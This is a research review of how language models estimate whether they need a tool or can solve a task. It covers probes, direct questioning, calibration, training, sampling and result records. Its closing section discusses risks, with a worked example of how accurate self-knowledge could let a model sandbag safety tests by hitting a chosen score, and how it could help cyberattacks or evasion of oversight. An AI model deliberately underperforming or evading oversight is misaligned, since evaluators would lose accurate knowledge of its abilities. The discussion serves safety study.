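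*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements for treating something inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The need probe is fairly accurate, at least on arithmetic. But the use requirement ties a belief to what the model does, and the central finding of Cheng, Fan and colleagues is that the models often act against what the probe indicates. That finding is as much a reason to doubt that the probe detects a belief as it is evidence that the models ignore one.

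The researchers pushed the model's activations along the action probe's direction and corrected between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions, which is good evidence that this direction affects tool calling. They did not run this test on the need probe because, they argue, no output faithfully shows what a model believes about its need for a tool. They describe the need probe's result as correlational.

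*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) finds that the instructions surrounding an agent create a default tendency to call tools, which the content of the user's request can suppress. If so, a model might make a needless call without having judged that it needed help, because the request did too little to suppress that tendency.

### Asking the model directly

Since the need probe may not reveal what a model believes, asking the model directly seems natural. Cheng, Fan and colleagues gave the same models the same questions, but first asked them to answer only yes or no to whether a tool was necessary. They then told each model to answer the original question, with its yes or no still in the conversation.

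The table compares the models' answers with their measured need. The column for unprompted calls, calculated from the paper's counts, applies the same measure to the calls the models made without being asked. The last two columns show how often a model acted against its own answer and how often being asked changed whether it made a call.

| Questions | Model | MCC of yes/no answers | MCC of unprompted calls | Acted against its answer | Calling changed |
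|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-8B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 2% | 49% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 4% | 30% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.15 | 5% | 18% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.23 | −0.07 | 20% | 29% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 13% | 21% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 | 0.06 | 36% | 35% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | undefined | 0.23 | 0% | 27% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | −0.04 | 0.10 | 10% | 27% |

The yes/no answers were poor indicators of whether a tool was needed, with an MCC of 0.23 at best. Overall, they were no better than the decisions the models made without being asked, doing better in three rows and worse in four. (Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to every question in TruthfulQA, which leaves the MCC undefined.) Asking first helps only if the model's answer is more accurate than the assumption it would otherwise act on, and for these models and tools it generally wasn't.

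The models mostly acted in line with their self-assessments. Qwen3-8B acted against its answer on only 2% of the arithmetic problems. The main exception was Qwen3-4B, which did so on 36% of the TruthfulQA questions. Each answer was part of the text the model was continuing and may itself have made the next step match, so the consistency may not be evidence of self-knowledge.

The question therefore changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. On almost half of the arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B made a different decision about the calculator after being asked, so its answers are weak evidence of what it would have done otherwise. A developer who tests an agent with such a question and then removes the question from the finished product has not tested the agent as released. If the question stays in, the developer needs to measure its effect on the final results, as with any other change to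 the instructions.

A smaller mismatch between tool use and need can be misleading, as Llama 3.1 8B shows. Without the self-assessment question, it searched on 220 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions and needed a tool on 98 of those. With the self-assessment question, it answered "no" every time and never searched. Its mismatch fell slightly, from 30.8% to 27.9%, because it avoided 122 needless searches, but it also lost the 98 searches it needed.

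The experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from self-assessment. An extra exchange about anything else, such as the topic of the question, might also have changed the model's tool calls. A comparison with a question unrelated to the model's abilities would help test this. Keeping the assessment in a separate conversation would stop the model from following its earlier answer, but it wouldn't make that answer more accurate.

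Asking for longer reasoning can reduce accuracy more. Sun, Liu and colleagues told models to consider whether they could solve a task directly before deciding on a tool. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. These models wrote that they would call a tool but never produced a valid call. The Qwen models didn't fail in this way, though the reasoning still made them skip some calls they needed on hard tasks.

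Warning a model that tools are expensive is a crude way to raise the cost *c* in the decision rule. The warning made six models call tools less often, but it didn't make them good at choosing which calls to skip. On easy tasks, they made about 0.55 fewer calls per task, which lowered their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. On hard tasks, they made only 0.35 fewer calls per task, but their accuracy fell by 11.1 points.

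### Letting a probe make the decision

A probe's predictions may be good enough to control tool calls even if the probe doesn't detect what the model believes. Cheng, Fan and colleagues tried this on questions they hadn't used to train the probe. They forced the model to begin a call when the probe predicted that it needed a tool, and blocked it from calling one otherwise.

| Model | Questions | Mismatch before | Mismatch after |
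|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% |
| | TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% |
| | TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% |

Because the probe now decides when to call a tool, the remaining mismatch is essentially the probe's error rate. Never calling a tool is a tougher baseline than the models' own decisions. For Qwen3-8B, it would have given a mismatch of about 14% on arithmetic and 26% on TruthfulQA, so the probe contributes less than the drop from 41.6% to 9.4% suggests. The probe still has a lower mismatch than this baseline in all four rows. However, these figures measure how well tool calls match the need for them, and a forced call may not lead to a right answer.

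Sun, Liu and colleagues did measure whether answers were right. They used several signals to steer Qwen3-4B, starting its reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question." One signal was a probe. Another, self-ask, was the probability the model gave to "No" when asked whether it could solve the task without tools. A third was the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100. Each signal has an adjustable cut-off, and the table shows a few settings. The last column applies the decision rule, subtracting 0.10 for each call.

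| What decides | Accuracy | Calls per task | Value if a call costs 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, unprompted | 89.2% | 0.94 | 0.798 |
| Self-ask | 87.1% | 0.76 | 0.795 |
| Self-ask, stricter cut-off | 85.5% | 0.62 | 0.793 |
| Stated confidence | 82.4% | 0.52 | 0.772 |
| Probe | 90.4% | 0.76 | 0.828 |
| Probe, stricter cut-off | 88.5% | 0.58 | 0.827 |

At this penalty per call, self-ask did no better than the unprompted model, while the probe did about three percentage points better. With a penalty of 0.20, self-ask beat the unprompted model by nearly three points and the probe beat it by more than six. So even a weak self-assessment can be useful when the penalty for a call is high enough.

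The model gave at least 40% of the tasks the same stated confidence score, so any threshold would make it use a tool on all of those tasks or on none of them. This is why three of the five thresholds the researchers tried gave exactly the same result.

On questions that required web searches, the probe cut Qwen3-4B's searches by up to 56% without lowering its accuracy. But on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two sets of questions that require several facts, telling the model that it had to use the tool also cut its searches by about half and left its accuracy almost unchanged. With a similar number of searches, the model was about three points more accurate with the probe than with that instruction.

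Knowing when a model needs help also isn't enough if the help is poor. In tests by Wu and colleagues on factual descriptions, Mistral Small 3.1 never searched when left to choose, and using a similar probe to make it search raised its score from 0.70 to 0.79. On the word problems with large numbers, the same approach made it use the calculator far more often, but its score fell from 0.51 to 0.43. The researchers also trained probes to predict whether a call would improve the answer, but these gave only small and inconsistent gains. The benefit of a call depends on the tool's output and how well the model uses it, and the activations before the call may contain little information about either.

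Most of this evidence comes from small open models that used a calculator or a search tool to answer one question at a time. Cheng, Fan and colleagues reported mismatch rates only for models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they say that longer tasks with several turns still need study. In such tasks, a call may prove useful only many steps later, and a tool may change files or send money as well as provide information. Larger models might also be more accurate when asked whether they need a tool, just as the best recent models are better at noticing that a tool is missing. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 still made both kinds of error, judging that it needed a tool when it didn't and that it didn't need one when it did. Many agent builders can't use a probe instead of asking the model, because probes require access to the model's activations, which the companies behind most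 leading models don't give their customers.

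## Ways to make self-assessment more accurate

A model's self-assessment can fail because its estimates are too high overall, because they don't separate the tasks it can do from those it can't, or because the model acts against them. These failures need different remedies. Correcting the estimates with past results takes little effort and fixes the average error, but it adds no information about individual tasks. Training can add some, but the wrong kind can badly damage the ability the model is supposed to assess. When an agent has the resources for a few trial attempts, the results are sometimes more informative than a trained model's self-assessment.

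| Remedy | What it mainly improves | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating stated estimates | Calibration | Past estimates with known outcomes |
| Training the model to judge itself | Discrimination | Many scored attempts and a training run |
| Rewarding a safe fallback | Action | A training run and a fallback worth taking |
| Reading internal signals | Discrimination and action | Access to activations, and labeled examples |
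| Teaching when to use tools | Action | Worked examples and a training run |
| Sampling several answers | Discrimination | Several full attempts at every task |
| Keeping a record of results | Calibration, and discrimination between kinds of task | Repeated work and reliable checks |

### Correcting estimates with past results

An operator who knows how a model's earlier estimates turned out can correct new ones without changing the model. Platt scaling, which almost eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error on finished patches, turns a stated probability *c* into a corrected one:

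corrected estimate = σ(*a* · log(*c*/(1 − *c*)) + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

The operator chooses *a* and *b* to fit the past results. For example, if *a* is 0.5 and *b* is −1.5, an estimate of 90% becomes 40%, and one of 70% becomes 25%.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted this correction on half of a set of scored answers and tested it on the other half. For Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the calibration error fell from 0.568 to 0.008. Temperature scaling, a simpler correction without *b*, reduced it only to 0.302. Without *b*, a correction can lower a 90% estimate towards 50% but never below it, so the estimate stays too high for a model that usually fails.

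Platt scaling leaves AUROC unchanged as long as *a* is positive. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested 22 combinations of model and task, and *a* was positive in all of them. Platt scaling would therefore make Model B's estimates in the first section usable, but not Model A's.

A single correction also assumes that the model is wrong by a similar amount on every kind of task. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) instead fits a separate curve for each cluster of similar cases. Two tasks with the same stated estimate can then get different corrected estimates, so this method can also improve discrimination. But each cluster needs its own scored cases, and an operator has none for a new kind of work. Borrowing a correction from other tasks is risky. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's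 errors were very different on two sets of exam questions.

### Training a model to judge itself

Yang and colleagues trained the Qwen and OLMo models described earlier to choose more accurately between solving a question and delegating it. The same weights produce both the choice and the solution, so training that changes one can change the other. The training labels come from the original model's attempts, so if training weakens the model, it learns to attempt questions that it can no longer solve. The researchers therefore had each trained model attempt the test questions again, and judged its choices against the new results.

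They first tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. When the examples contained only the label, "solve" or "delegate", the six models kept an average of 33.7% of their maths performance and 19.9% of their science performance. On maths, the two largest Qwen models kept 84% and 89%, while the other four kept between 2% and 13%.

Qwen3-4B's training on science shows how this can go unnoticed. Its choices increasingly matched the original labels, while its accuracy on the questions fell sharply. A developer who checked only agreement with the original labels would have thought the training was working.

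Training with a written reason before each label did much less harm than training on bare labels. The bare-label training also used a learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights) ten times that used for reinforcement learning. The researchers tested a lower rate only with written reasons, so the high rate may have caused some of the damage.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a short analysis and a choice, and earns +1 if the choice matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The model responds to each question 16 times. Training then makes each response more or less likely according to its advantage *A*, which compares its reward *R* with the rewards of the whole group:

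*A* = (*R* − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

If 12 of the 16 choices are right, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each right choice gets an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all 16 choices are the same, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

This was a serious problem for the Qwen models, which chose to solve almost everything. The researchers therefore started training with questions on which the model's 16 choices differed, before using the full set. Without this warm-up, Qwen3-8B still chose to solve 484 of the 490 maths questions after training, and its macro-F1 was 0.49, compared with 0.77 with the warm-up.

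The table shows averages over the six models.

| Training | Maths macro-F1 | Maths performance kept | Science macro-F1 | Science performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
| Bare labels | 0.48 | 33.7% | 0.39 | 19.9% |
| Labels with the model's own reasons | 0.71 | 88.4% | 0.61 | 87.6% |
| Labels with a larger model's reasons | 0.71 | 90.5% | 0.62 | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 100.8% | 0.64 | 102.0% |

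Individual models trained with reinforcement learning reached 0.75 to 0.89 on maths and 0.57 to 0.69 on science. On science, reinforcement learning led to only slightly better choices than training on written reasons, and its main advantage was that the models kept their ability.

A fine-tuned model can delegate about the right number of questions but misjudge which ones it can solve. After training with a larger model's reasons, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the maths questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its choices to solve or delegate were right, so it would have done better by never delegating. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its choices were right.

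Some of the improvement comes from recognising types of question. When the researchers shuffled the trained models' choices within each source of maths problems, the scores fell by only 3 to 10 points. Training raised Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 from 0.51 to 0.80, and its shuffled choices still scored 0.70. About two thirds of its gain could therefore come from delegating more of the competition problems, without predicting which individual ones it would fail.

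The trained models did learn something specific to themselves. On 722 Python problems, the researchers compared each Qwen model's choices with its own success rates and with those of OLMoE, a model from another laboratory. After accounting for OLMoE's success, the choices had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the Qwen model's own success. The correlation with OLMoE's success, after accounting for the Qwen model's own, was only 0.04 to 0.09.

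### Does the training carry over?

None of the models had trained on judging code, so the Python problems also tested whether self-assessment transfers to a new subject. Macro-F1 rose from 0.36 to as much as 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.41 to as much as 0.63 for Qwen3-4B. The models attempted 11% to 33% of the hard problems, down from nearly all of them. But Qwen3-4B, after training on maths, still attempted 80% of the medium problems, although it solved only 32% of them in a single try.

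Transfer between maths and science was less even. Models trained on science scored 0.78 and 0.79 on maths, nearly as well as models trained on maths. When trained on maths and tested on science, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.63, but Qwen3-4B scored only 0.51, about the same as random choice. A developer can't assume that an agent trained to judge itself on one kind of work will judge itself accurately on another.

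Yang and colleagues also used the trained models as routers, which answer some questions themselves and send the rest to a larger model. After training, Qwen3-4B sent 73 of the 490 maths questions to a model with 235 billion parameters, and the pair got 80% right, compared with 70% before training. If the 73 questions had been chosen at random, the pair would have got 72% right. Each choice of whether to send a question took about 0.4 seconds.

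A router also has to predict whether the larger model will do any better. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the ±1 reward with the probability that the chosen model would answer correctly, minus a penalty for choosing the larger one. This is the previous section's decision rule for tool calls, with the larger model as the tool. On science questions, the resulting router produced more correct answers than the other practical methods for the same number of calls. When the penalty was high, however, it learned never to delegate.

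Self-assessment can also help decide what a model should learn next. The researchers used trained models to pick out medical questions the models would probably delegate, left out extreme cases, and used the rest for further training. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 42% to between 56% and 57%, compared with 48% after training on all 50,000 examples. For Qwen3-1.7B, the selected examples were little better than random ones. This use of self-assessment suits gaps in skill, which a new tool may not fill.

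### Learning from how whole tasks turn out

An agent's task can take dozens of steps, and only the final result shows whether the agent succeeded. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, with every action, its confidence that the whole task would succeed. If *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the main reward for each step is

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

If the true chance of success is *p* and the model states confidence *c*, the expected reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)², which is highest when *c* equals *p*. With a 20% chance of success, a model that states 20% earns 0.84 on average, while one that states 90% earns 0.35. Leng and colleagues found that ordinary reward models create an incentive to state high confidence, which this reward removes.

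In ALFWorld, the set of simulated household tasks, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Most of that drop came just from the agent learning how often it fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts.

The change at the first step matters more for self-assessment in advance. In a check of 64 tasks, Hathidara had the untrained agent always choose its most probable output, and its first-step estimate was exactly 50% every time. After training, its first-step estimates had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70, even though the agent had chosen only one action and received no response. The share of tasks it completed stayed at about 20%.

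The agent had learned which tasks it would fail, but at the first step, its confidence was no better than chance at telling successful attempts at the same task from failed ones. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, training did improve this ability early in an attempt.

Training also added little if an operator could wait a few steps before choosing which tasks the agent should continue. On the half of the ALFWorld tasks where the agent's average confidence over the first three steps was highest, it completed about 36% before training and 35% to 36% afterwards. The untrained agent could already rank tasks by its chance of success once it had seen some results of its actions.

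A model may also make a good estimate and then act against it, as when the agents in an earlier test sent money without verifying the transfer. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* by training models to take a safe fallback when success is unlikely. If the reward is 1 for success, 0 for failure and *r* for the fallback, the model should fall back whenever its chance of success is below *r*.

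The researchers found that simply adding this middle reward to ordinary reinforcement learning made training brittle. Their own method produced models that largely kept their ability and used the fallback selectively. This method requires a safe fallback, such as leaving a database unchanged and reporting the problem.

### Reading internal signals

Probes can improve a model's decisions without retraining it. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced MeCo, which uses a probe to check a model's own answer about whether it needs a tool.

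1. Another model writes example requests, each with a yes or no about needing a tool and a short explanation.
2. The researchers give the model each example under two contrasting instructions, one calling for good judgement of its own limits and one for poor judgement, and record its activations.
3. They find the direction along which the activations differ most consistently between the two instructions. This direction is the probe.
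4. When a user makes a request, the model first answers yes or no to whether it needs a tool, and the probe scores the activations at that word.
5. MeCo accepts a "yes" only if the score is high enough, and a "no" only if it is low enough. The two cut-offs are different, because scores for the two words aren't comparable.

The researchers tested MeCo on Metatool, a set of 1,040 requests, some of which need a tool. They compared it with the model's plain answer and with a simpler method that applies a cut-off to the probability of "yes". The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

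| Prompt | Model | Plain answer | Cut-off on "yes" | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | Llama 3 8B | 58.3 | 62.7 | 74.0 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 68.8 | 73.7 | 79.6 |
| | Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 73.1 | 74.7 |
| With reasons and five examples | Llama 3 8B | 61.9 | 63.5 | 65.0 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 84.6 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| | Mistral 7B | 69.0 | 71.2 | 75.4 |

MeCo did best in every row, but a better prompt sometimes helped more. For Llama 3 70B, a prompt that explained when a model might need a tool and gave five examples raised the accuracy of the plain answer to 84.6%, higher than MeCo achieved without the explanation and examples. When the decision was whether to look up a document, the simple cut-off raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 63% to 75%, and MeCo added only one more percentage point.

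Fine-tuning on 4,000 examples also beat MeCo on Metatool for most models and prompts, but it transferred badly. It lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B's plain answers from 80.3% to 61.0% on new requests that came with a description of one available tool.

The main weakness of these tests is that they use the same answer key for every model. GPT-4 Turbo scored lower than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on deciding when to look things up. The researchers attribute this to its more recent knowledge. It already knew more of the news items, so it looked up fewer, which counted as a mistake under the shared key. MeCo's scores therefore show how well it recognises requests that usually call for a tool, more than how well it detects a particular model's limits. The researchers also didn't test whether the better decisions led to better final results.

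Other probes miss cases too. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trained a probe on GPT-OSS's activations to predict whether each step of an agent's work needed a tool. It flagged 74% of the steps that needed one and wrongly flagged 23% of those that didn't. The probe is more accurate than assuming that no step needs a tool only if more than about 24% of steps need one, by the inequality in the argument for asking first. For a similar probe on Gemma, the threshold is about 30%.

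Such probes are cheap to run for anyone with access to a model's activations, because the model computes them anyway.

### Teaching when a tool is needed

Qian and colleagues, who introduced the term "tool overuse", tried to train models to avoid it with a method called SMART. They wrote over 3,000 questions that each mixed something models handle well with something they don't. Some combined simple arithmetic with a difficult calculation. Others combined a stable fact, such as who runs Apple, with a changing one, such as the company's newest chip. A third group contained vague requests that the model could complete only by asking the user for missing details.

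GPT-4o split each question into steps and marked which ones needed a tool. It then worked through the steps, running the tools and adding a short reason for each decision to use one or not. The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on GPT-4o's output.

SMART training reduced both overuse and underuse of tools. On average, the trained models made 24% fewer tool calls than the same models given tools and a prompt, and their performance was 37% higher in relative terms than that of the best untrained or tool-free version. On maths, Mistral 7B went from 3.9 calls per question to 0.6, and its accuracy rose from 13% to 23%. On the vague requests, however, most models asked the user more questions than before. Mistral Nemo went from 1.8 questions per request to 3.3 and recovered 78% of the most important missing details, up from 31%.

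The researchers measure overuse as the share of all questions that a model can answer alone but uses a tool for anyway. If it can answer a share α of the questions alone, and uses a tool on a share β of those, then

overuse rate = α · β

On the GSM8K school maths problems, training lowered this rate from 66% to 38% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 30% to 16% for Mistral 7B. On harder maths problems, Llama's rate hardly changed (35.6% to 35.2%), although it made fewer than half as many calls. It made fewer calls per question, but still called the tool on nearly as many questions that it could have answered alone. The largest Mistral model also lost accuracy on maths, from 76% to 70%.

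SMART used the same GPT-4o markings for every model, so it teaches which steps usually need a tool, not what the model being trained can do. *AdaVDR* (2026), a method for agents that research questions about videos, adapts the training to the model by giving more weight to tool calls that find information the model can't recover without them. This raised the share of necessary calls from 54.6% to 76.2% on one benchmark and from 53.2% to 74.5% on another. The training takes more computation because it has to check what the model could do with each call removed.

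### Measuring instead of asking

Checking whether several sampled answers agree often works as well as a trained self-report, and sometimes better. The table shows macro-F1 scores from tests by Yang and colleagues.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, science | OLMo2-7B, maths | OLMo2-7B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report after reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Agreement among 3 answers | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
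| Agreement among 10 answers | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The trained self-report did better than sampling on maths but worse on science. Ten samples were not always better than three. Qwen3-4B's self-report on a maths question took about 150 tokens (the short pieces of text a model produces), while each sampled solution could run to 4,096. However, sampling needs no training, so it may still take less compute overall for an agent that handles few tasks.

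Repeating a task to see whether the results agree is impossible when the agent can't safely repeat the action. For example, checking an agent's ability to send an invoice this way could mean sending the same invoice three times. The method is also hard to apply to long pieces of work, because two correct programs can look completely different. Running the same tests on both programs would make them comparable, but those tests could judge the work directly.

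A short trial on part of the task takes less work and can be more informative, provided someone can check the result. But an agent that succeeds on only 74% of pages would still get the first ten pages of a long document right about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so ten successes leave a lot of doubt. A trial can quickly expose a serious weakness, but showing that an agent is 99% reliable takes far more than ten pages.

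The first steps of an attempt are a less useful test of ability if nobody checks the result. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tried to predict which coding attempts would succeed from the task description and counts of the agent's actions so far. Among attempts at the same task, its predictions were close to chance.

A record of past results was much better at separating tasks. In the same study, predicting success from the share of earlier attempts that had solved a task gave an AUROC of 0.97 across tasks, because agents solved most tasks nearly always or nearly never. Within a single task, the AUROC was exactly 0.50, because this method gives every attempt the same estimate.

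An agent rarely meets the same task twice, so its record has to cover kinds of task rather than individual tasks. This makes the record less precise, and in tests by Yin and colleagues it didn't always predict better than the model's overall average. Consulting a record takes almost no effort, but building one requires many tasks and a reliable way to check each result. An agent has no record when it tries something for the first time, and an old record may mislead after a developer updates the model, just as the original labels did after fine-tuning.

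A model may not use the record well even when it is in the prompt, as the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues showed. Having the agent's software apply the record avoids this problem. For tools, the record should include results with and without the tool, as in Wu and colleagues' tests, because a failure without the tool doesn't show that the tool would have helped.

### The risks of accurate self-knowledge

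An agent that knows its limits can avoid taking on work it will fail at, damaging files, or wasting money on a hopeless attempt. Barkan and colleagues point out that the same knowledge can be dangerous. In a cyberattack, a failed action can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict which of its actions will fail is more useful to the attacker, even if it has no new technical skills.

Accurate self-assessment would also help a model underperform on purpose, or "sandbag", which it might do to appear less capable in a safety test. To reach a particular score, it has to know which questions it can answer. Suppose it aims for 50 out of 100, tries its best on 50 questions that it expects to get right, and deliberately fails the rest. If it is overconfident and gets only 35 of those 50 right, it misses its target by 15 points. Barkan and colleagues think that current models would miss their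 targets by enough for testers to notice.

The researchers raise similar concerns about models that try to gain resources or evade oversight, since a failed attempt could expose them. Overconfidence currently limits these risks, but the researchers warn that calibration could improve quickly and recommend testing it in each new generation of models. In their contract experiment, several models made much better decisions after only a few failures, which gives some reason for concern.

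The risk depends partly on whether the improvement is built into the model, as it is with training, or kept outside it. If an operator corrects the model's estimates in separate software, or keeps a record that the model can't see, the system can avoid serious failures without making the model better at hitting a chosen score. However, keeping the improvement outside the model doesn't protect against a person who misuses an agent, because that person can also record the agent's successes and failures.
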